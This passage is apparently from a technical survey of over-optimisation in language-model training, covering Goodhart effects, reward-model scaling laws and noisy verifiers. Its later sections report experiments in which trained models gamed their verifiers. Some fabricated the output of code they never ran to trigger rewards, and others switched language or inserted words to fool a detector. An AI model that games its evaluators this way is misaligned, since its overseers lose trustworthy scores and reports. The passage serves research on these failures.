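Hoy and colleagues' results are also less favourable to ES than their conclusion. Even with 100 steps per task, Countdown accuracy fell by about 10 points over the later tasks, though the runs varied a lot. In a single run with the Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes that large drift leads to forgetting. It trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other kinds of task. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but single-answer accuracy on those tasks hardly changed for two models and rose by about 1.5 points on average for the third. The paper attributes Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 prompts per task, so small training sets could have contributed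 to the forgetting in both studies.

Hoy and colleagues also moved models along the direction of the ES update and along random directions, and accuracy on MMLU and IFEval fell similarly in both cases. Overfitting doesn't explain this result, because a random direction contains no information about the training prompts. Drift alone therefore seems able to cause this kind of damage. Repeating the Countdown run with several population sizes and more training problems would show how much each cause contributes.

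### How to tell drift from over-optimisation

A trainer can usually tell the two apart by plotting three curves during a run:

- the unperturbed model's score on a fixed set of training prompts
- its quality on held-out prompts, measured by the best evaluator available
- its accuracy on a benchmark unrelated to the task

The average score of the perturbed models is a poor substitute for the first curve, because it can fall while the model itself improves.

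If the training score and held-out quality fall together, drift is a likely cause and over-optimisation is ruled out. If the training score rises while held-out quality falls, over-optimisation is the likely cause, but drift can produce the same pattern when quality includes something the score misses. For example, if the evaluator checks only the answers to puzzles, a model might get better at solving them while its explanations become less clear.

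Changing N or α helps separate these cases. With standardised scores, halving α halves the expected progress per step, so a fair comparison needs twice as many steps. The squared length of the drift is then half as large for the same progress.

| Change | If drift is the cause | If over-optimisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Double N | The loss is about half as large | Quality starts to fall at about the same training score |
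| Halve α and double the number of steps | The loss is about half as large | Quality starts to fall at about the same training score |

Plotting quality against the training score instead of the number of steps therefore helps distinguish over-optimisation from drift. If over-optimisation is the cause, runs with different N or α should follow roughly the same curve. If drift is the cause, runs with a larger N or smaller α should have higher quality at the same score. These predictions are approximate, and both problems can occur in the same run.

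A trainer can also raise N partway through a run whose training score is falling. In the example with 128 directions, raising N from 4 to 32 after the score had settled at 0.19 would bring it back to about 0.82 within 200 steps. A real model might recover less if it had drifted too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

The check that takes the least compute needs no further training. The trainer adds random noise of scale α√(T/N) to the original model's weights and tests the noisy copies on the same benchmarks. For Abdi and colleagues' 500-step run, that scale is about 0.002. If the noisy copies lose as much accuracy as the trained model did, drift is enough to explain the loss. If they lose less, drift could still be responsible, because curvature may have risen during training. Adding the noise to the checkpoint with the highest training score would partly account for this.

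## When does training fit the measurement error instead of the quality?

Any method that favours high scores also favours positive errors. Often quality still improves, but by less than the score does. Quality can fall if a few errors are very large, or if the error stays the same long enough for training to fit it.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an evaluator scores n candidates once each and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates could be n answers to one prompt, as in best-of-N, or n checkpoints from a training run. Their true quality has a standard deviation of v, and the scores contain error with a standard deviation of s. Both follow bell curves, and the error is unrelated to quality. Write aₙ for the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.04 for n = 30. The winner's score then exceeds the average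 score by

aₙ · √(v² + s²)

Quality accounts for a fraction v²/(v² + s²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same fraction of any candidate's lead is real. The winner's true quality therefore exceeds the average by

aₙ · v² / √(v² + s²)

With n = 30 and v = s = 1, the winner scores 2.89 above average but is only 1.44 better, so half of its lead is measurement error. A larger n still improves the winner, and with 1,000 candidates the true gain would be 2.29.

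Luck accounts for more of the winner's lead when the candidates are close in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each checkpoint answers its own 200 prompts, so that the standard error s is about 3.5 points. On average, the winner scores 5.7 points above the mean, but its true accuracy is only 0.4 points above the mean. Scoring the winner again would reveal the luck only if the new error is independent of the first.

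Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper showed that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate, but more slowly than the paper claimed. When the true values are one standard error apart, the overestimate averages 0.54, not 0.22, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so the estimate can be badly inflated even when the choice is usually correct.

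Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks each estimate towards the value expected before measuring. In the example with v = s = 1, it halves every candidate's lead. This corrects the bias in the expected gain, but it doesn't change which candidate wins if all the scores are equally noisy. The adjustment also requires a value for v, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to prior assumptions, arguably more so after selection.

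Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the same effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that no inexact measure can avoid the effect. In their model, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, choosing by the measure inflates it but still improves the goal.

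The formula also applies to an ES update, with v equal to σ|g|. The ratio v/√(v² + s²) is then κ, the fraction of the signal that remains after noise. Independent bell-shaped error therefore slows training but does not reverse its direction.

### Rare but very large errors

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never more than five standard deviations from zero. Some evaluators make large errors more often, such as a judge model that gives full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the scores are exact, except that a random 1% of answers get 10 extra points. The table shows averages for best-of-N.

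| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if all scores were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 7.43 | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 9.49 | 0.83 | 2.75 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer mostly works with up to about 25 candidates. A group of 200 usually contains at least one overrated answer, which is selected even though its quality is ordinary. By then true quality has fallen by almost half, although the score has kept rising. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even though the measurement error is unrelated to quality. In much larger groups quality recovers, to about 1.5 with 1,000 candidates, because the selected answer is then the best of several overrated ones.

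If there is no limit to how large the errors can be, quality may never recover. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed error, where the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They considered a program that accepts only candidates with scores of at least t, and assumed that:

- the error is statistically independent of true quality
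- true quality has a finite average
- the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it
- very high quality is much rarer than an equally large error, so that tᵖ · P(quality > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero for some p above 1

The average quality of the accepted candidates then returns to the average of all candidates as t rises. Extremely strong selection therefore does no better than picking at random, however high the scores are.

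Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and both follow standard bell curves. Quality and error are then about 10 billion times more likely to both exceed 5 than the error alone is to exceed 10, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. Now suppose quality still follows a bell curve, but the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while quality and error both exceed 5 over 400,000 times less often. Nearly all candidates with scores above 10 therefore have ordinary quality and a huge error.

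*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a similar model to show that the outcome can be worse. If the measurement error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. When two candidates both have excellent scores, we should then expect the higher-scoring one to be worse.

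### Does staying close to the starting model help?

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely to protect against reward-model errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model's errors follow the 1/x³ rule, and a new model differs only in that one answer in 100 has an error above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A model that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers gains the same 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0024. In general, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its average quality stays about the same.

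The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In this example, the starting model would produce an error above 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ answers, so a method that learns from sampled answers would never encounter one unless learning from smaller errors first made larger ones more likely. Kwa and colleagues also expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more often increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which would still allow quality to improve.

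They proved a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the best model's true quality rise without limit.

Real reward models seem closer to this second case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled texts looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score extremely highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors.

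A bounded score, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the catastrophic case. Milder over-optimisation can still happen, since the extra 10 points in the best-of-N example are also bounded and still made quality fall between 25 and 200 candidates. ES is less vulnerable because its score is usually an average over many prompts, so one overrated answer has little effect, and rank weights limit the influence of an extreme average. But if some perturbations make the model produce overrated answers more often, their average scores will be higher, and the update will move towards those perturbations.

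Experiments with reward models have nevertheless found that quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error depends on quality, which breaks the assumption of independence. Even mild dependence can stop quality from improving. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and scores are exact for answers with quality above 1 or below −1. For the answers in between, the score has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because such answers far outnumber excellent ones with the same score. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected answers tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because the best of the mediocre answers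 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but selection still rarely finds the excellent answers.

### Errors that training can follow

A much smaller error can do more harm if it has a slope. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its true quality is −½(x − 1)² − ½y². The best model has x = 1 and y = 0. The evaluator makes no random errors, but it has a taste for y, which could stand for the length of the answers:

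score = −½(x − 1)² − ½y² + y

Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the gradient of the score in small steps. The two weights rise together towards 1.

| x and y | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Halfway through training, the model is better than it was at the start. By the end it has lost all of that improvement, although its score rose throughout. The early steps help because raising x improves quality a lot, while raising y from zero barely reduces it. Later, raising x further helps little, and each increase in y reduces quality more than the one before.

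The same reasoning applies with any number of weights. Write g for the gradient of true quality and b for the gradient of the error. Training moves the weights along g + b, so true quality changes at the rate

|g|² + g · b

Quality falls once the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Early in training, g is usually long and the first term dominates. Near the best model, g shrinks but b does not. Moving along b now lowers quality, so g points against b. At the halfway point in the example, g is (½, −½) and b is (0, 1), so the two terms are ½ and −½ and cancel.

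The loss of quality depends strongly on the slope of the error. If the score adds c · y instead of y, training ends with a true quality of −½c². With c = 0.5, quality falls only slightly, from a peak of −0.1 to −0.125. With c = 2, it peaks at −0.4 and ends at −2, which is four times as far below the best possible quality as it was at the start.

This example does not depend on backpropagation. Because the score is quadratic, the average two-point update follows the same path at any σ. Averaging more measurements would only make the model follow that path more closely. A lower learning rate would delay the decline but not prevent it. If the slope of the error changed at random from step to step, its effects on y would mostly cancel, and the model would end up fluctuating around (1, 0).

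### Where a followable error comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other variants of Goodhart's law, each of which can give the error a slope. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limits. Likewise, a reward model trained only on answers of up to 300 words may score 2,000-word answers wrongly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

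In causal Goodhart, the measure relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no more informative. This is over-optimisation only if the extra length makes the answers worse, an effect represented by −½y² in the example.

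In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals games the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not carry over to models that can.

The example also shows why training can be riskier than choosing among existing answers. Best-of-N only picks from answers the model already produces, so it reaches unusual lengths only by drawing very many of them. Training changes the weights so that each step makes still longer answers likely. A slope that is harmless among the starting model's answers can therefore make the trained model's answers much longer.

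### How a fixed prompt set produces one

Training can fit the sampling error of a fixed prompt set even if the evaluator has no systematic preference. This error also has a slope, because the changes to the weights that raise the score differ slightly from prompt to prompt. The average over 100 prompts differs from the average over all possible prompts, and the difference acts as a fixed b.

A larger set of prompts weakens this pull. The length of b is proportional to 1/√n for n random prompts, and the final loss in the two-weight example grows with the square of the slope. Four times as many prompts should therefore reduce the loss from this source to about a quarter.

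Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far someone can exploit a fixed test set using nothing but scores. They studied machine-learning competitions in which participants submit predicted labels and see their accuracy on a public leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard uses n yes-or-no labels, which the participant can't see. Their attack works as follows:

1. The participant submits k lists of random guesses.
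2. The leaderboard returns a score for each list.
3. The participant discards the lists that score below 50%.
4. For each label, the participant takes a majority vote among the remaining lists.

When k is much smaller than n, the combined list beats chance by about 0.23 · √(k/n). Each remaining list is right slightly more than half the time, purely by luck, with an average advantage over chance of about 0.4/√n. The vote adds up these small advantages, while the rest of the guesses mostly cancel out.

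With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the combined list should score about 57%. The standard error of a score on 4,000 labels is only 0.8 points, so anyone who forgot about the earlier submissions would take 57% as overwhelming evidence of skill. The best single list would score only about 52.3%, because the vote combines the luck of about 200 lists instead of relying on one.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of which determined the score. The combined guesses did no better than chance on the other 8,000, so all of the improvement in the score was measurement error.

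An ES update combines random perturbations in much the same way. In the leaderboard example, weighting every list by how far it scored above or below 50%, as ES does, would give about 62% instead of 57%. An ES run also makes many queries compared with the size of the usual prompt set. A run of 500 steps with a population of 30 scores 15,000 perturbed models, often on only a few hundred prompts. Those scores would give a learner that could choose each answer separately more than enough information to fit the whole set.

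Training can't adjust each of a language model's answers separately, because changing the weights affects its answers to many prompts at once. Changes that help on the training prompts often help on similar ones, which probably explains why ES can do well on new problems after training on a small fixed set. The attack therefore shows how much measurement error could be fitted, while the model's structure determines how much of it training does fit.

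Overfitting also appears milder in real competitions. Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest whose public leaderboard was based on 3,600 test items. The public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain. But the participants were trying to predict photo quality and used the leaderboard as a check, whereas an ES run gets all its information from the scores.

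### Accuracy that more queries can't buy

With independent error, a trainer can get as close to the best model as desired by taking enough measurements. Persistent error can limit how close the trainer gets, regardless of the number of measurements. *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles* (Singer and Vondrák, 2015) gives an extreme example where a very small error hides almost all information about where the optimum is.

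Their problem has d settings, each between 0 and 1. Someone secretly divides the settings into two equal groups, A and B. The loss, which should be as low as possible, is

½ + (sum of A − sum of B) / d

The lowest loss is 0, with every setting in A at 0 and every setting in B at 1. The evaluator returns ½ if the true loss is within ε/2 of ½, and the exact loss otherwise. A search without information about the groups will almost always try settings whose sums in A and B are nearly equal, so the loss typically differs from ½ by only about 1/√d. If ε is somewhat larger than that, virtually every query returns ½ and gives no information about the groups.

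Singer and Vondrák proved that for an error of size d^(−(1−δ)/2), where δ is any small positive constant, a search can make a number of queries that grows exponentially with d^δ and still, with near certainty, end almost ½ above the lowest loss. Setting everything to ½ at the start would have done as well. Averaging doesn't help, because the evaluator returns the same wrong value each time a point is queried, and the values at nearby points are wrong in the same way. For d = 7 billion, 1/√d is about a thousandth of a percentage point, and no evaluator of language models comes close to that precision.

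Li and Risteski (2016), in *Algorithms and matching lower bounds for approximately-convex optimization*, located the limit more exactly. They considered convex functions with a slope of at most 1, on a region with a diameter of 1. If the search has to get within ε of the minimum, the largest persistent error it can tolerate is roughly

max( ε²/√d, ε/d )

If the error is above this level, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee success with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε. For d = 10,000 and a target of ε = 0.1, the error must be below about 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than the target. Lowering the target to 0.01 requires the error to be another 100 times smaller. These figures ignore constant factors, which are large in the proofs.

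Below the limit, Li and Risteski's method succeeds, and it closely resembles ES. It perturbs the current point in random directions, multiplies each direction by the score it received and averages the results. With perturbations of length r, an error of size Δ can reduce the update's progress by at most about Δ√d/r. Longer perturbations shrink this effect, but they also blur the function by an amount proportional to r, so the best length is proportional to the target ε. This resembles the trade-off that sets the best σ for independent noise. Longer perturbations do not protect against an error like +y, which has the same slope at every scale and grows large across the region.

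These limits apply to the worst possible error, placed where it most obscures the true quality. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2023) stresses that Li and Risteski's threshold is not a general limit for random noise. Some persistent error, such as the fine roughness that Dailey and colleagues found in accuracy, behaves much like random noise. If only a few directions affect quality, their number would presumably replace d in the formulas and make the limits much less severe.

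The lower bounds also describe a different failure from the two-weight example. Singer and Vondrák's evaluator gives almost every candidate the same score, so a search can't find the improvement, but the scores don't lead it to worse candidates. With +y, the scores consistently favour changes in a harmful direction. A fixed prompt set can cause both failures, by hiding a real improvement that doesn't show on those prompts and by rewarding a change that helps only on them. Once the differences between models are smaller than this error, scoring more perturbed models on the same prompts can't show which ones are truly better, and finding out requires new prompts or a more accurate evaluator.

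## What have experiments found when models are optimised against imperfect scores?

Nearly all the experiments use reinforcement learning or best-of-N, not zeroth-order training. Some optimise against reward models trained on a limited number of comparisons, and others against verifiers that sometimes mark answers wrongly. Moderate rates of random mistakes have mostly just slowed learning. Quality has stalled or collapsed mainly when the evaluator consistently accepted some kind of wrong answer that the model could learn to produce.

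### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one of the smaller reward models, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

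As optimisation went on, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gain = d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the optimiser and the reward model.

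For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly with N. It is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 147 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in quality.

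Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, because β fell steadily as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

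As explained earlier, independent bell-shaped error can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model scoring answers unreliably when they differ from its training data. They treat the gold model as correct, so their experiments can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods' gold scores were much closer, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

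Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference methods train a language model on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work by Rafailov and colleagues (2024) that found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods. This makes sense if over-optimisation comes from the limited set of comparisons, since direct methods have to extrapolate from them too.

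### How much quality can a set of comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue, the largest possible gain in true quality is of the order of

√( min(log M, K) )

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation v. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. An evaluator compares M pairs of answers, and nobody knows the answers' quality or the prompt when choosing the pairs. A program then sees the prompt and the results of the comparisons, and picks a relevant answer. Its average gain over the starting model is at most

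v · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof gives two bounds on the gain, one from the data and one from the KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, so choosing any other answer gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even with their exact quality available, the program could only choose the best of them, and the best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most v√(2 log n).

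The bound on improvement under a KL limit follows from treating the quality of answers in the pool as a bell curve with standard deviation v. The starting model samples answers without regard to quality, so their average quality equals the pool's. Raising this average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2v²), so a KL limit of K allows a gain of at most v√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a program can come within a constant factor of the bound. The evaluator compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, and the program ranks these answers by their number of wins. For each prompt, it draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. If the comparisons are noisy, the errors mostly cancel with enough data, because each answer's share of wins averages over many comparisons.

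According to this law, the useful KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. Quality grows even more slowly, with √(log M), which rises from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The theory doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. Its program uses the best possible estimate of each answer's quality, and with that estimate, raising K beyond what the data can support neither improves nor reduces quality. The fall must therefore come from how real reward models differ from this ideal, for example by giving confident scores to unfamiliar answers.

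To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the choices of a gold reward model with 70 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N reached its highest gold score. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers to favour high scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

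In some runs, noise added to the gold model's choices changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold score that a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounts for.

| Reward model | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
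| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Slow growth with M is well supported, since curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. It is less certain that the growth follows √(log M) rather than log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, log M fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.990 on exact labels and 0.954 on noisy ones under best-of-N. The two functions are so similar over this range that distinguishing them would take far more data. For the two larger models, though, √(log M) fitted significantly better on exact labels.

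The result for noisy labels is only partly reassuring. A high R² means that the curve kept its shape, but the gains could still have been smaller than with exact labels. The noise was also mild, because it mostly reversed choices between answers of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm.

Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues didn't train a language model on any of these scores. Both methods only choose among the starting model's own answers, so the tests don't cover the larger changes that training can make. Aouad and colleagues also chose N using the gold score, which a trainer normally can't do.

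### When a verifier makes random mistakes

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors of both kinds. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. A right answer then earns a point with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, and the difference is

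J = 1 − a − b

If J is positive, training moves the model towards right answers, but more slowly as J shrinks. If J is zero, the marks contain no information about which answers are right, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. A verifier that flips every mark with probability p has J = 1 − 2p, so learning should reverse only when p exceeds 50%.

In practice, learning suffers well before that, because training runs have a limited length. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 374 short programming problems. Each program's score was the share of unit tests it passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed every test result for the whole group of answers. With exact scores, the model averaged 89.0% on held-out problems late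 in the run.

| Groups reversed | J | Result compared with exact marks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | 0.9 to 0.6 | Less than 1 point different |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.0 points lower |
| 40% or more | 0.2 or less | Much lower |

These differences are uncertain because there were only 90 held-out problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

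Reversing a whole group is also an easy kind of noise to learn from. It turns every Aᵢ in the group into −Aᵢ, so the average update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2p. Independent errors in single marks are more harmful because they change which answers in the group look better than others. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each test result separately with a probability of 10%, the model finished about 3 points below the run with exact marks. When they flipped all of an answer's test results together with the same probability, it finished about 2 points below. Each setting had one or two runs, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

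Other studies disagree about how much random error a model can tolerate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found little loss with 40% of labels flipped, and another that found a larger effect but could undo it with a correction equivalent to changing the learning rate. In their own experiments on arithmetic, random error rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Those errors affected only right answers or only wrong ones, so J never fell below 0.5, the value it would have if a quarter of all marks were flipped.

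### Wrong answer keys and spurious rewards

A right answer rejected because of a random flip may be accepted the next time its question comes up. But if the answer key is wrong, the verifier always rejects the right answer and accepts the key's wrong one, so for that question J is about −1 between those two answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies overlooked the damage noisy data does. Those studies reported that improved training methods could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong keys contained many correct answers. After they rechecked the data and removed the correct answers, models trained on wrong keys did 8 to 10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. The improved methods did no better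 than basic GRPO. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

According to Egashira and colleagues' account of this work, performance collapsed completely when the answer key contained random answers, while wrong answers from another language model only reduced the gains. Perhaps mostly sound reasoning can lead a model to the same mistakes as another model, so the verifier still rewards some useful reasoning.

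Some models have improved when trained on rewards that have little to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported this for Qwen models on mathematics and called the rewards spurious. Plesner and colleagues describe Zhu and Kang's paper as a rebuttal. Such gains wouldn't necessarily show that a model had learned mathematics from these rewards. Plesner and colleagues' setup suggests another way a model could improve. They deducted a quarter of a point whenever an answer contained no code block, and added no noise to this penalty. Even with half the groups reversed, a model could still learn to finish its program and put it in a code block. Many early answers were unfinished, so this alone could raise the results considerably.

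### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Model-based verifiers rarely make mistakes at random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 87.1% on the real tests, while the best result with exact marks was 90.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, even as the judge's score kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong results for each correct one it accepted.

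This looks like over-optimisation, but the evidence is one run per judge, and it compares the judge's marks on training problems with real test results on held-out problems. The two judges also differ in many ways, so the runs don't show which of the smaller judge's mistakes caused the decline.

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that each made one consistent mistake but otherwise marked answers correctly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO. With an error-free verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

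| The verifier's mistake | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stopped rising at a lower level |
| Accepts close answers, but only on one side | Ended even lower |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising at a lower level |
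| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to nearly zero |

False negatives did little lasting harm here because the model could avoid them and still answer correctly, for instance by dropping the format that the verifier rejected. When the verifier rejected English, almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. False negatives can still block learning if the model cannot avoid them, as when a verifier rejects every answer in some subject.

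False positives remove the training signal. Once the model had learned to give roughly correct sums, the verifier accepted nearly all its answers. All the answers in a group then scored 1, so each Aᵢ was zero and learning stopped within about 50 steps.

A word trigger could do more damage, depending on what the model wrote along with the word. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked out the sum as before. Models that learned to write "python" produced code that was never run, then made up its output. They did this instead of working out the sum correctly, and their accuracy collapsed.

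To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They measured how often the starting model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases caused collapse if they appeared in worse answers and a plateau if they appeared in better ones. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers mostly disappeared during training.

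The error rate before training did not reliably predict these results. A verifier that accepted close answers only above or only below the right one made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse models, probably because it taught them to aim consistently too high or too low. J did not predict the results either. The verifier with the "python" trigger never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, and the theory for random errors rules out a collapse in that case.

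A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be misleading for the same reason. Egashira and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language-model verifiers marked a fixed set of mathematical answers more accurately than rule-based verifiers did, but were easier to exploit, and training with them produced worse models.

### When many prompts share a mistake

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should make every answer the verifier accepts more common by the same factor, without changing the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time. A fifth of its accepted answers are wrong, and the same is true of the ideal trained model.

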